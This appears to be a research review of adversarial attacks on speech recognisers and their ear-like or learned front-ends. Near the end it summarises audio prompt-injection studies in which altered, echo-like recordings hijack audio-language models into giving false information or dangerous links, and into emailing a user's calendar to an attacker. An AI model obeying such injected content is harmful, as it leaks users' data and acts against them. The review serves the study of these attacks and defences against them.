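Few researchers have attacked recognisers that have ear-like front-ends. In the existing experiments, attackers had to add much more noise to fool recognisers using some ear-like features, but no features stopped the attacks, and those that most closely imitate the ear were not always the hardest to attack. The better-checked result concerns adding random noise after the cochleagram is computed, which crudely imitates the random firing of auditory nerve fibres.

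### Gammatones, masking and subtraction

Shah and Raj compared nine kinds of features in modern recognisers. All nine start from an ordinary short-time Fourier spectrum, so even the most ear-like lack phase locking.

Their gammatone features use 80 filters and a cube root. Their frequency-masked features delete every component below the masking threshold, as Dompteur does, and then take a cube root. The threshold formulas come from Qin and colleagues, except that every frequency counts as a masker, not just the peaks. This raises the thresholds and deletes more sound, because the model adds up the contributions of all maskers. A combined version applies the gammatone filters first.

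The third design is new. It imitates the suppression between neighbouring frequencies by subtracting a wide gammatone filter from a narrow one with the same centre:

D(i,j) = G₁(i,j) − G_α(i,j)

Here i is the number of the filter, j is the frequency, G₁ is the normal gammatone filter and G_α is the same filter with its bandwidth multiplied by α. The weights of G₁ and G_α each add up to 1, so the weights of D add up to 0. Shah and Raj then divide each filter by the sum of its positive weights, Σ max(D(i,j), 0). A simplified filter covering five frequencies shows the effect:

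| | Two below | One below | Centre | One above | Two above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wide filter | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Difference | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| Difference after division | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

A tone at the centre with an energy of 1 gives an output of 0.5. Adding an equally strong tone two steps away lowers the output to 0, whereas the narrow filter alone would still give 0.5. Energy spread evenly over all five frequencies also gives 0, so these features emphasise peaks in the spectrum.

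This subtraction imitates the cochlea only loosely, because it is the same at every sound level. But it needs only a different table of weights, so it runs as fast as a Mel filterbank. It also gives an attacker a new way to lower a band's value, by adding energy beside the band.

### More noise, but still the attacker's sentence

Shah and Raj trained two network designs, a Conformer with 13 million parameters and a Branchformer with 104 million. They used 960 hours of English audiobooks (LibriSpeech), 452 hours of TED talks (TEDLIUM) and 917 hours of Spanish audiobooks. Only the Conformer trained on LibriSpeech came in all nine versions.

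The targeted test used Qin and colleagues' masked attack. The table gives the results for the Conformer, leaving out two sets of features, including MFCCs, that did badly on clean speech. "Power-normalised" refers to Kim and Stern's features without the final cosine transform.

| Features | WER on clean speech | SNR of the attack | WER against the attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log Mel | 5.25% | 21.3 dB | 6.62% |
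| Gammatone | 4.65% | 15.2 dB | 13.24% |
| Plain log spectrum | 4.66% | 15.0 dB | 3.68% |
| Power-normalised | 5.69% | 13.4 dB | 8.09% |
| Frequency-masked | 5.71% | 10.8 dB | 19.12% |
| Gammatone, frequency-masked | 5.02% | 10.1 dB | 7.35% |
| Difference of gammatones | 5.27% | 8.6 dB | 0.00% |

The recogniser was as accurate on clean speech with the difference of gammatones as with log Mel features, but the attacker had to add about 19 times as much energy. The attack still made the recogniser output every target phrase without a mistake. The gap was similar for the larger Branchformer, with an SNR of 13.6 dB for the difference of gammatones and 25.1 dB for log Mel.

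These figures come from only 10 recordings because the attack takes so much computation. All the error rates against the attacker's phrase are multiples of 1/136, which suggests that the target phrases contained about 136 words in total. If so, the 6.62 per cent for log Mel corresponds to nine wrong words. The 12.7 dB gap is probably too large to be luck, particularly as it appeared in both networks. The order of the features in the middle of the table means little.

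Shah and Raj expect a perturbation at an SNR of 8.6 dB to be very noticeable. This is likely, since the perturbation has about a seventh of the energy of the speech, but they inferred it from the SNR and did not run a listening test.

### A plain spectrum in second place

The untargeted attack limited the SNR and tried to reduce accuracy as much as possible. At every limit, the difference of gammatones lost the least accuracy and log Mel lost the most. The plain log spectrum was second best. The gammatone, frequency-masked and power-normalised features performed about the same as each other, and much worse than the top two.

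The plain log spectrum came second, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that resembling the ear protects a recogniser. It has no ear-like filters, spaces its frequencies evenly, has about five times as many values as the gammatone features, and uses a logarithm that gives faint sounds large values. It still did clearly better than the gammatone features against the untargeted attack and roughly matched them against the targeted one.

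Log Mel features came last in this comparison and the plain log spectrum came second, even though both use a logarithm. The logarithm alone therefore can't explain why log Mel did so badly, although it might do more harm when combined with Mel bands.

The gammatone features are better compared with the difference of gammatones. Both use the cube root. The main difference is the subtraction, though they also differ in an initial filter that changes the balance between low and high frequencies, so the subtraction is the most likely reason for the improvement. It may help by removing energy spread evenly across neighbouring frequencies, but Shah and Raj did not test which property of the filter matters.

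Adding frequency masking to the gammatone features helped against the targeted attack, which hides its perturbation under louder sounds, and lowered that attack's SNR from 15.2 to 10.1 dB. It made little difference against the untargeted attack, because an attacker who isn't trying to hide the perturbation this way has no reason to put it where this front-end deletes it.

Shah and Raj also tested the recognisers on ordinary noise and distortion using Speech Robust Bench, which has more than 100 such conditions. The table shows how many percentage points each recogniser's WER rose above its WER on clean speech.

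| Recogniser and speech | Log Mel | Gammatone | Difference of gammatones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformer, English audiobooks | 23.73 | 20.02 | 21.03 |
| Branchformer, English audiobooks | 16.54 | 17.37 | 16.93 |
| Branchformer, TED talks | 28.89 | 29.42 | 30.72 |
| Branchformer, Spanish audiobooks | 25.59 | – | 28.44 |

Against everyday noise, the ear-like features beat log Mel only in the small network. In the larger one, error rose least with log Mel on all three collections. The difference of gammatones, which had best resisted computed noise, did worst relative to log Mel in Spanish. It was also slightly less accurate on clean Spanish speech, with a WER of 6.43 per cent against 6.20 for log Mel.

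### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

A white-box attack relies on the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a small change to each sample would affect the output. As *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains, a defence can make the attack fail by making the gradient useless, even though just as many perturbations would still fool the model. Researchers call this gradient masking.

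*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways in which this happens:

- A step in the calculation has no usable gradient, for example because it jumps between two values.
- The model adds randomness, so the gradient differs from one run to the next.
- The gradient grows or shrinks enormously on its way back through a long calculation.

The problem was common among early defences of image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and got round seven.

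*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* reports attacks on four networks that remove noise from speech. Masked perturbations could make all four output gibberish, but Full-SubNet+ was noticeably harder to attack because its gradients exploded, a form of protection that better attacks usually overcome. Neither network size nor input type explained the differences in robustness.

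Shah and Raj suspect gradient masking in their frequency-masked features. As with Dompteur, the attacker gets no sign that making a deleted component louder would help. The targeted attack on these features had the highest error rate in the table, 19.12 per cent, although it did not add the most noise. One would expect this result if the attacker's search kept getting stuck.

The difference of gammatones might have a milder version of the problem. The slope of a cube root is E^(−2/3)/3, which is 0.33 when E is 1 but about 3,300 when E is 0.000001. Even in a loud vowel, the subtraction can bring a band close to zero whenever the neighbouring frequencies nearly cancel the centre. The gradient could then be very large in one band and very small in the next. The logarithm is even steeper near zero, but a log Mel band gets that low only when it is almost silent.

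The perfect transcripts show that the attacker's search worked on the difference of gammatones, but it may not have found the quietest perturbation that would succeed. The true SNR could therefore be higher than 8.6 dB.

There are standard ways to check for gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) lists a large gap between single-step and multi-step attacks as one warning sign, because it means the gradient at the starting point was a poor guide. Black-box attacks use no gradient, so masking doesn't affect them. A tester could also compute perturbations on the log Mel recogniser and try them on the ear-like one. Shah and Raj report none of these checks.

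### Random noise after a cochleagram

Dapello and colleagues tested the effect of randomness in nerve responses instead of the ear's filters, and checked more carefully for gradient masking. Their network had to identify which of 793 words was in the middle of a two-second clip. Its front-end was a cochleagram with 211 filters, spaced between 50 and 10,000 Hz according to the ERB formula. It sampled the envelope of each filter's output 200 times a second and raised it to the power 0.3 to compress it.

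In the random version, they added independent Gaussian noise to every value of the cochleagram, both in training and in use. They had no nerve recordings to guide the choice of noise level, so they tried five standard deviations from 0.03125 to 0.5. Robustness peaked at 0.125, which is a lot of noise, since the average cochleagram value was only about 1.1 times as large.

The attack was untargeted and limited how far each sample of the waveform could change. It took 32 steps, each using the average gradient of eight runs to reduce the effect of the network's randomness. Under this attack, the random network was far more robust than the same network without noise, and nearly as robust as a network trained on attacked recordings, a method called adversarial training. Adversarial training took about 114 hours, compared with about 18 for the random network on the same computers. The adversarially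 trained network had a clearer lead when Dapello and colleagues instead limited the total energy of the perturbation.

Three results make gradient masking an unlikely explanation:

- A network trained with noise remained much more robust than the ordinary one when the noise was switched off for the test and the attack. Its gradients were then no longer random.
- Attacks became more effective as they went from a random perturbation to one step, and again from one step to many.
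- Averaging over more than eight runs did not make the attack any stronger.

Training with the noise therefore seems to make the later stages less sensitive to small changes in the cochleagram, and this benefit remains when the noise is off. Noise during use seems to add further protection.

Dapello and colleagues attribute the second benefit to overlap between the responses to the original and perturbed recordings. Because of the noise, a single recording can produce a range of responses. If a perturbation shifts that range only slightly, most responses to the perturbed recording could also have come from the original. They tested this by training a simple classifier to distinguish the two sets of responses, using 5,000 responses to each of 10 sounds. The classifier did badly when the perturbation was small and improved as the perturbation grew.

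A simplified calculation shows why the protection has a limit. If a perturbation always shifts the cochleagram by the same amount, an ideal classifier that knows both averages makes errors at this rate:

error rate = Φ(−D / 2σ)

D is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. The cochleagram has 211 × 390 = 82,290 values. With σ at 0.125, changing each value by 0.0002 gives an error rate of 41 per cent, close to guessing. A change of 0.001 gives 13 per cent, and a change of 0.004, only about 3 per cent of the average value, gives about two errors in a million. Many small changes can therefore add up to a difference that the noise no longer hides.

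Robustness peaked at a middle level of noise because stronger noise, though it would hide larger perturbations, would also make the responses to different words overlap.

The experiment gives little evidence about the benefit of ear-like filters, because every network in it used the same cochleagram and none used log Mel features. Its task was also much simpler than transcription. The network without noise was the least robust. Dapello and colleagues mention one sign that the filters might matter too. In earlier work on images, noise gave less protection after an ordinary learned first stage than after filters modelled on the brain's visual cortex.

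### Filters modelled on the auditory cortex

In *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Kavalerov, Zheng and colleagues (2021) imitated a later stage of hearing, in the auditory cortex. Neurons there respond to patterns of change over time and frequency, such as a band of energy that rises in pitch, and tend to ignore steady background noise. The researchers hoped that features tuned to such patterns would force an attacker to change the speech noticeably.

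They applied the idea to wake-word detection, in which a small network detects a word like "Alexa" before the main recogniser starts. Their baseline was their own version of a network that Amazon staff had published. In the cortical network, 48 fixed filters process the log Mel spectrogram before the detector receives it. The filters cover four speeds of change (from 4 to 32 cycles a second), six widths of spectral pattern and two directions. Because the filters lose some fine detail, the network also receives the original spectrogram, with 90 per cent of its values randomly removed during training.

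Kavalerov and colleagues attacked three copies of each network with four white-box methods. In each attack, they looked for a universal perturbation, a single noise that causes errors whatever speech it is added to. At the same level of distortion, the noises were always less effective against the cortical network. Noises computed for the baseline were fairly steady, while those for the cortical network pulsed over time, as expected if its filters remove steady sound.

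The protection came with some loss of accuracy at the strictest setting, which allowed one false alarm every 10 hours. At that setting, the baseline missed 7 per cent of wake words and the cortical network missed 10 per cent. At one false alarm an hour, both missed 5 per cent.

The experiment did not test the original hope, since all the attack noises were audible, even at an SNR of 25 dB. It also did not test perturbations made for a single recording, which can usually be quieter than universal ones. The cortical network starts from the same log Mel spectrogram as the baseline, so its advantage must come from later processing. This is some evidence that a recogniser can become harder to attack without a more ear-like first stage.

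### The cost of attacking different spectrograms

*From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2020) compared MFCCs, plain Fourier spectrograms and wavelet spectrograms as representations of sound. A wavelet is a short wave that the program stretches or squeezes to match different frequencies. Wavelet spectrograms give finer timing at high frequencies and finer frequency detail at low ones, roughly as the ear's filters do.

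The study used sounds such as sirens, dog barks and drills, and did not cover speech recognition. The researchers trained the same network design on each kind of picture and ran six attacks. Nearly all the attacks scored above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is complete success. The clearest difference was in how much computation the attacks needed. On a collection of city sounds, the most demanding attack took between 2,600 and 3,800 gradient calculations with MFCCs or Fourier spectrograms, and between 4,700 and 4,900 with wavelets.

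Esmaeilpour and colleagues also found that, on average, settings that made a network more accurate made it easier to fool. Wavelets don't fit this pattern well, as they gave the highest accuracy and slightly more robustness. A later version of the study, *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022), reports the same inverse relationship between accuracy and robustness.

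The number of calculations measures the attacker's computing time, not the loudness of the perturbation, and modern hardware can do a few thousand calculations quickly. The attacks also edited the pictures directly, so some of the altered pictures may not correspond to any sound. The study therefore shows that the choice of picture affects how much computing an attack takes, but not whether wavelets would make an attack on speech more audible.

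### Attacks on cochlear spikes

Little work from 2025 or 2026 attacks a recogniser through a detailed model of the cochlea or auditory nerve. Most new ear-like front-ends address other problems. In *BiEAR*, for example, Meng, Ambikairajah and colleagues (2026) imitated the feedback the brain uses to adjust the cochlea, and tested whether it helps to locate several speakers in unfamiliar rooms. *Cochleagram-based Noise Adapted Speaker Identification System for Distorted Speech* (2025) uses cochleagrams to identify speakers in noisy recordings. The tools for an attack now exist, since the network in *An Efficient Neural Network for Modeling Human Auditory Neurograms for Speech* lets a program calculate gradients from the nerve's firing rates back to the sound wave.

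The closest recent experiments are on spiking neural networks, which pass on information as brief pulses, or spikes, much as nerves do. A cochlear model turns each recording into spikes, which are the network's input.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2025), in *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks*, attacked a network that recognises spoken digits in English and German. Each recording has 700 channels and 1,000 time steps, giving 700,000 positions that each either contain a spike or are empty. The attack added or removed spikes and succeeded on every recording that the network had classified correctly. On average, it changed 0.0585 per cent of the positions, or about 410. Most positions are empty, so the changes are a larger percentage of the number of spikes. A single universal pattern that changed 0.57 per cent of the positions fooled the network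 78 per cent of the time.

The network was only 76.6 per cent accurate before the attack. More importantly, the attack changed the spikes rather than the sound. Neighbouring channels of a cochlea respond to the same vibrations, so there may be no sound that would alter only those 410 positions. Raptis and Stratigopoulos suggest that an attacker could turn the universal pattern into sound and play it to the device, but they report results only for spikes.

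In *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, Dikmen (2026) tested a network that recognised 35 spoken commands from the output of a cochlear model, grouped into 140 channels and 5-millisecond time steps. For each of 100 recordings, Dikmen tried every possible move of a single count, roughly one spike, to the time step before or after, producing 725,070 altered inputs.

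The network had classified 84 of the recordings correctly, and for 13 of these at least one such move produced an error. Five recordings accounted for 93 per cent of the moves that caused errors. These errors are not visible in the average accuracy, which rose slightly, from 84.00 to 84.54 per cent, because other moves corrected existing mistakes.

Dikmen's complete list shows what an ordinary attack would have missed. A search that tried the moves in the order given by the gradient had to go through 73 per cent of the candidates before it found a harmful one for each of the 13 recordings. A tester who tried fewer would have declared some of these recordings safe.

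## Do larger models and learned front-ends close the gap with listeners?

Large recognisers trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech now match or beat listeners in some kinds of background noise, but they are still easy to attack. Networks that learn their first stage from raw sound, instead of using a log Mel spectrogram, often end up with filters close to Mel bands, and attacks succeed on them too. If the sound goes to a language model that can send emails or download files, an attack can trigger those actions as well as spoil a transcript.

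### Filters learned from raw sound

A network that learns its own filters takes the audio samples x directly as input. Its first layer slides short filters along these samples, and each filter outputs a weighted sum, y(n) = Σ h(l) x(n − l). In an ordinary network, training sets each weight h(l) separately.

Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Speech and Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, allowed much less freedom. Each SincNet filter passes all frequencies between a lower limit f₁ and an upper limit f₂ and blocks the rest, so two numbers determine all its weights:

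h(n) = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n), where sinc(x) = sin(x)/x

With 80 filters of 251 samples each, training adjusts 160 numbers instead of 20,080. Each filter's frequency limits start at those of a Mel band, and training moves them if that reduces errors.

On TIMIT, SincNet had a phoneme error rate of 17.2 per cent, compared with 18.1 for an ordinary first layer and 18.3 for Mel features. On recordings with noise and echoes, its WER was 37.2 per cent, compared with 40.1 for both alternatives. When Ravanelli and Bengio added heavy noise between 2,000 and 2,500 Hz, SincNet learned to avoid that range after only an hour of speech. When they trained it to identify speakers, its filters concentrated around the usual pitch of voices and the lowest resonances of vowels. Learned filters therefore adapt to the task and the recordings, so they will resemble the ear's only if ear-like filters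 suit both.

*Low-Level Physiological Implications of End-to-End Learning of Speech Recognition* (Coppieters de Gibson and Garner, 2022) trained SincNet repeatedly to see which filters it would learn. Around 30 to 40 filters stayed narrow and together covered the whole frequency range. The paper also tested 30 filters started on each of four scales. The narrow filters ended up closest to the Mel scale from three of these starting points, and about equally close to the Mel and Bark scales from the fourth, which was based on the ERB formula. They always ended up furthest from Greenwood's map of the cochlea, even when they had started on it.

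LEAF, which Neil Zeghidour and colleagues at Google introduced in 2021, learns both its filters and its compression. It divides the energy in each band by a running average of that band's recent energy, which weakens steady sounds and emphasises onsets, much as adaptation does in the auditory nerve. Its filters usually start on the Mel scale. Mark Anderson, Tomi Kinnunen and Naomi Harte reported in 2023 that, in tests on detecting speech and identifying birds, filters of this type moved little from wherever they started. Trained filters that resemble the Mel scale can therefore reflect the starting point as much as the training.

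### Wide filters and the midbrain

SincNet also learned wide filters, each covering a range that several narrow ones already covered. Coppieters de Gibson and Garner tested whether these were useful. With 30 fixed narrow filters, the phoneme error rate was 18.0 per cent, and adding 16 fixed wide ones lowered it to 17.7. This gain of 0.3 points is small, given that Ravanelli and Bengio's results had varied by 0.15 to 0.2 points from run to run. When the filters were trained, the rate was 17.5 per cent whether or not the wide ones were included at the start.

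Wide filters may help separate voiced sounds from noise. If a filter covers nine equally strong components, the harmonics of a vowel can peak together each time the vocal folds close and sum to nine times the height of one component. The components of a hiss have unrelated timing, so their sum is typically only √9, or three, times as large. A log Mel front-end squares the strength of each frequency before adding, which removes this advantage.

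In principle, the network could build a wide filter by adding the outputs of narrow ones, but SincNet's next step reduces the number of samples and loses some of the timing information needed to do this. When Coppieters de Gibson and Garner moved that step one layer later, the error rate fell from 17.5 to 16.8 per cent, although the network still learned some wide filters.

They know of no structure in the cochlea that acts as such a filter. They suggest that the midbrain could build one from the signals of many nerve fibres, because phase locking preserves the timing. This is only a hypothesis, as they recorded no brain activity.

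### The first stage of wav2vec 2.0

The first stage of wav2vec 2.0 is a stack of seven layers rather than a conventional filterbank. The filters in the first layer are only 10 samples (0.6 milliseconds) long, too short to separate frequencies much less than about 1,600 Hz apart. By comparison, an auditory filter at 1,000 Hz is about 80 to 130 Hz wide. Any finer tuning has to come from the later layers. Each output of the seventh layer covers 400 samples, and successive outputs are 320 samples apart, so the network has the same 25-millisecond window as Whisper and a step twice as long.

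This design has no fixed step that discards phase or takes a logarithm of band energies. The network first learns to predict hidden stretches of unlabelled speech and is then fine-tuned on transcribed speech. It has no built-in masking or adaptation like the ear's, and learns them only if they help with those tasks.

### Large models in ordinary noise

The variety of the training data seems to matter more for everyday robustness than whether the front-end is learned. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper, which uses log Mel features and was trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings, with a large wav2vec 2.0 model, which learns its features from raw sound and was fine-tuned on 960 hours of audiobooks. Both had a WER of 2.7 per cent on clean audiobook speech. On other collections, including phone calls and meetings, Whisper averaged 12.8 per cent and wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3 per cent.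 Because the training data also differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the front-end, but it shows that learning from raw sound was not enough to make wav2vec 2.0 robust.

Muhammad Shah and colleagues tested several leading recognisers on Speech Robust Bench and found that larger models tended to be more robust.

Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff compared recognisers with British listeners in 2024. They tested both on speech in speech-shaped noise and pub noise at several levels, and on speech recorded through face masks. Listeners beat both sizes of wav2vec 2.0 and the small Whisper model. The large Whisper model beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise. Pub noise contains other voices, and listeners may be better at following one voice among several.

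### Attacks on Whisper and its rivals

Olivier and Raj showed in 2022 that Whisper's tolerance of ordinary noise did not protect it from noise computed to fool it. They could ruin its transcripts, or make it output a chosen sentence, with perturbations at an SNR of 35 to 45 dB, which have between one three-thousandth and one thirty-thousandth of the energy of the speech. They could also spoil the transcripts of Whisper's multilingual versions by fooling the language detector.

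More recent tests give similar results. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) attacked four recognisers with Carlini and Wagner's method and with a masked attack. They chose a different target sentence for each of 100 recordings. The table gives the results for models trained and run with standard 32-bit numbers. Every attack on these models produced its exact target.

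| Recogniser | WER on clean speech | Segmental SNR, Carlini and Wagner's method | Segmental SNR, masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 2.03% | 26.4 dB | 23.9 dB |
| Based on wav2vec 2.0 | 2.04% | 18.5 dB | 19.9 dB |
| Transformer | 2.15% | 28.4 dB | 24.8 dB |
| Recurrent network | 2.80% | 13.3 dB | 13.9 dB |

The recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0 was as accurate as Whisper but needed louder perturbations. Prescott and colleagues' untargeted attack had also done less damage to wav2vec 2.0 than to Whisper. These results don't establish that the learned front-end is the reason, because networks like the recurrent one normally use Mel features, and it needed the loudest perturbations of the four recognisers. The recurrent network was also the least accurate of them on clean speech.

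Pizarro and colleagues found that these attacks often stopped producing the attacker's sentence when Whisper stored numbers in a different format, which rounds them differently. The switch hardly changed Whisper's transcripts of ordinary speech, but in one case it raised the WER against the attacker's sentence from 0 to 92.6 per cent. The researchers compared the output only with that sentence, so the increase doesn't mean that Whisper recovered the original words.

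Choosing the format at random is therefore an easy way to defend against an attacker who doesn't expect it. But an adaptive attack computed for all three formats at once succeeded every time in tests on German speech with the wav2vec 2.0 recogniser. Its perturbations were only 1 to 2.4 dB louder than those of the ordinary attack.

### Rebuilt speech that survives a loudspeaker

The Muting Whisper attack puts the same prepared sound before every recording to make Whisper output nothing. In tests by Liao and colleagues, it raised the WER of Whisper's small version to 99.5 per cent. After that model was trained on attacked recordings, the attack raised its WER to only 6.1 per cent.

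Their own feature-vocoder attack, which withstood the same training, adds a small change δ to a recording's learned features q. A second network, the vocoder V, then turns the result back into sound:

altered sound = V(q + δ), where the size of δ is at most a tenth of the size of q

The vocoder has learned to produce speech, so the change sounds like slightly different speech rather than added hiss. Rebuilding the speech does little harm by itself. The WER was 6.6 per cent when the researchers kept the vocoder but removed the part of the calculation that seeks errors.

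They also played 100 altered recordings of three speakers through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them with smartphones. The WER was 78.23 per cent, compared with 7.45 per cent for unaltered speech played and recorded the same way. In Qin and colleagues' earlier tests, the masked perturbations that listeners usually missed had failed even in simulated rooms. A change spread through the speech itself may survive playback better, as speech does.

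This attack is untargeted, which makes it easier than forcing the recognizer to output a chosen sentence. The phones faced the loudspeaker indoors at a fixed volume, and Liao and colleagues call the test preliminary. They report no separate listening test for the replayed sound.

Perturbations computed on the small version of Whisper also worked on larger and unrelated models. They raised the WER to 53.0 per cent on the large version, 42.1 on wav2vec 2.0 and 39.8 on HuBERT, which also learns from raw sound. The large version's WER was lower than the small version's, but this doesn't show that it is harder to attack, because the perturbations were computed for the small version.

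### Attacking words before the speaker says them

Someone who wants to disrupt live speech cannot compute a perturbation for words the speaker has not yet said. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, partly overcame this problem by predicting the words. Their system transcribes the first one to four seconds of speech, then uses a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how the text continues. Another network uses the sound and the predicted text to produce a three-second perturbation.

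At its most effective setting, this raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 from 2.05 to 35.63 per cent, about three times the rate under an earlier live attack. The text accounted for up to 20 percentage points of the effect. The perturbation lasted only three seconds, so words outside that time were mostly unaffected.

With no delay between listening and attacking, the system even beat a standard attack that had access to the whole recording. The standard attack probably searched poorly, since an attacker who knows the whole recording should do at least as well as one who has to guess part of it. The test without a delay also overstates the live system's performance, because the system needs about 0.6 seconds to produce its perturbation. Xie and colleagues limited the SNR to 20 dB, but listeners may still hear the perturbation.

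### When the listener is a language model

An audio-language model connects a sound encoder to a large language model, so a user can ask it to summarise a meeting or identify a song. Several of these models, including Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral Mini, use an encoder derived from Whisper and therefore start from a log Mel spectrogram. Some can also search the web, download files or send emails.

A speech recogniser only transcribes a recording, but a language model may act on what the recording contains. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the user gives the model. Hou, He and colleagues tested five leading models with four kinds of malicious audio in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* and found large differences between the models.

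*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses computed sound instead of spoken instructions. The attacker alters a recording without knowing what the user will ask about it. The altered sound makes the model begin its answer with text the attacker chose, such as a refusal to help or a command to download a file. The model may then follow that text as if the user had requested it.

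To make the attack work for any request, Chen and colleagues computed each alteration using 100 requests and tested it on 100 others. They attacked 13 models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. The average success rate ranged from 79 to 96 per cent, depending on the type of misbehaviour.

Those two extremes come from only the three models that could use tools. The 79 per cent is for a two-step task in which the model had to look up the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. Voxtral Mini did this only 59 per cent of the time, because it often asked the user for permission before sending the email. For misbehaviour that needed no tools, such as giving false information or a dangerous link, the averages across all 13 models ranged from 84 to 94 per cent.

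SpeechGPT was the exception, with attack success rates of 15 to 42 per cent. It converts sound into a sequence of symbols from a set of 1,000, while two similar models use more than 16,300. Chen and colleagues think the small set leaves the attacker fewer ways to influence the model.

The attacker needs the model's internal parameters, or weights, but many companies publish these. Chen and colleagues computed attacks on public models and sent them to commercial services from Microsoft and Mistral. Attacks that had worked on the public models succeeded 52 to 98 per cent of the time on two services that run versions of the same models, depending on the misbehaviour. They succeeded 14 to 65 per cent of the time on a third service, which combines the same sound encoder with a larger language model.

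### An echo instead of a hiss

Futurism described the altered sound as "completely undetectable to the human ear", and Chen and colleagues call it imperceptible in their paper. They used calculated measures and no human subjects, so neither claim is based on a listening test.

The attack adds a pattern of delayed, weaker copies of the sound to each short stretch of the recording, which resembles the echo of a room. It starts from the measured echo of a real room and adjusts the pattern until the model fails. A listener may well hear the echo but assume it came from the room where the recording was made.

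The calculated scores don't show whether people can hear the alteration. For speech, the SNR was 29.3 dB and the PESQ score was 3.16, but Chen and colleagues compared the altered sound with a copy of the original that already included the room's echo. The scores therefore don't measure the added echo, which is probably the most noticeable part of the alteration. A PESQ score of 3.16 is also only slightly better than the 3.0 that Nafez and colleagues got for speech with a steady hiss between the words.

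The Futurism article describes a hypothetical video that plays in the background and takes over a nearby smart speaker. Chen and colleagues gave the recordings directly to the models and did not test real devices, so they did not show that this attack would work. Their results apply better to a recording that a user uploads or an online meeting that an assistant transcribes. Microsoft also pointed out that the tests used the model alone and that developers can add protection in the applications they build around it.

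Most of the defences that Chen and colleagues tried gave little protection. Warning the model about injected instructions usually lowered the attacks' success rate by less than 7 percentage points. When they asked the model to check its own answers, it caught 28 per cent of the attacks. They also adapted four audio transformations from WaveGuard, the detector by Hussain and colleagues, but these detected attacks little better than guessing.

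The weight the model gave to the recording relative to the user's request was a better sign of an attack. A detector based on this caught 93 per cent of the attacks, and 98 per cent of its alarms were correct. The detector caught 69 per cent when the attacker took it into account, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

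## Does the mismatch at the front-end cause the vulnerability?

Speech networks remain vulnerable when their front-end is modelled on the cochlea, and training them differently can make them much harder to fool without changing the front-end. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the trained network is the main cause. The front-end still matters because it affects how loud a perturbation has to be to fool the network, and it gives many recognisers some of the same weaknesses.

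### Two explanations

According to the front-end explanation, recognisers are vulnerable because a log Mel spectrogram can give inaudible sound large values, and training on ordinary recordings does little to make the network ignore them. If this is right, a front-end that treated sound as the ear does would remove most of the vulnerability. A perturbation that fooled one recogniser should also tend to fool others that compute the same features.

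Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed the network explanation in a 2019 study of images, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Training data contain many patterns that help predict the right answer, but only some survive small changes to the input. A network trained only to make few errors uses both fragile and robust patterns, while people rely on the robust ones. An attacker can therefore alter the fragile patterns to indicate a wrong answer, and a person sees almost no difference.

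In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered training pictures slightly so that a network mistook each one for something else, such as a dog for a cat. They then relabelled each picture with the network's wrong answer, so nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified unaltered pictures far better than chance. The perturbations must have contained real information about what cats look like, in a form that people don't use.

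Speech probably contains such patterns too. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' tests, ordinary Kaldi made almost 50% more errors when a filter removed the inaudible sound. If the network explanation is right, recognisers should be vulnerable with any front-end, and training should be able to change that.

The two explanations can both be partly true. Suppose the front-end f turns a sound into features and the network g turns the features into a score for some word. For a single feature, a small perturbation δ changes the score by about:

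change in score ≈ g′ × f′ × δ

Here f′ is how much the feature changes for a given change in the sound, and g′ is how much the score changes for a given change in the feature. With many features, the contributions add up. In an earlier example, an inaudible tone raised one band of a log Mel spectrogram by 3 units. If the network's score moves by 0.01 per unit, the tone shifts it by 0.03, which hardly matters. If the score moves by 2 per unit, the tone shifts it by 6, which could easily change the recognized word.

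An engineer could reduce either factor, so showing that one is large doesn't establish which one causes the vulnerability. The most informative experiments vary either the front-end or the training and keep the other fixed.

### Noise that a network recognises as a word

Feather and colleagues gave two speech networks the same kind of cochleagram as input. One network had nine stages and the other was much deeper. Both had learned to name the word in the middle of a two-second recording.

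To make each model metamer, the researchers stored a network's activity A for a recorded word at one stage, then repeatedly adjusted random noise to reduce the mismatch:

mismatch = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

A′ is the activity the new sound produces at the same stage, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squares. The network stayed fixed through all 24,000 adjustments to the sound. Feather and colleagues accepted the result only if the network assigned it the same word as the original and the two sets of activity matched far better than those of randomly paired recordings.

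Twenty listeners took the main test online, after a check that they were wearing headphones. The researchers used 400 recordings, each with a different word in the middle. Each listener heard only one version of each recording, either the natural speech or a metamer made at one of the stages. They then typed one of 793 possible words, so someone guessing would be right about once in 800 attempts.

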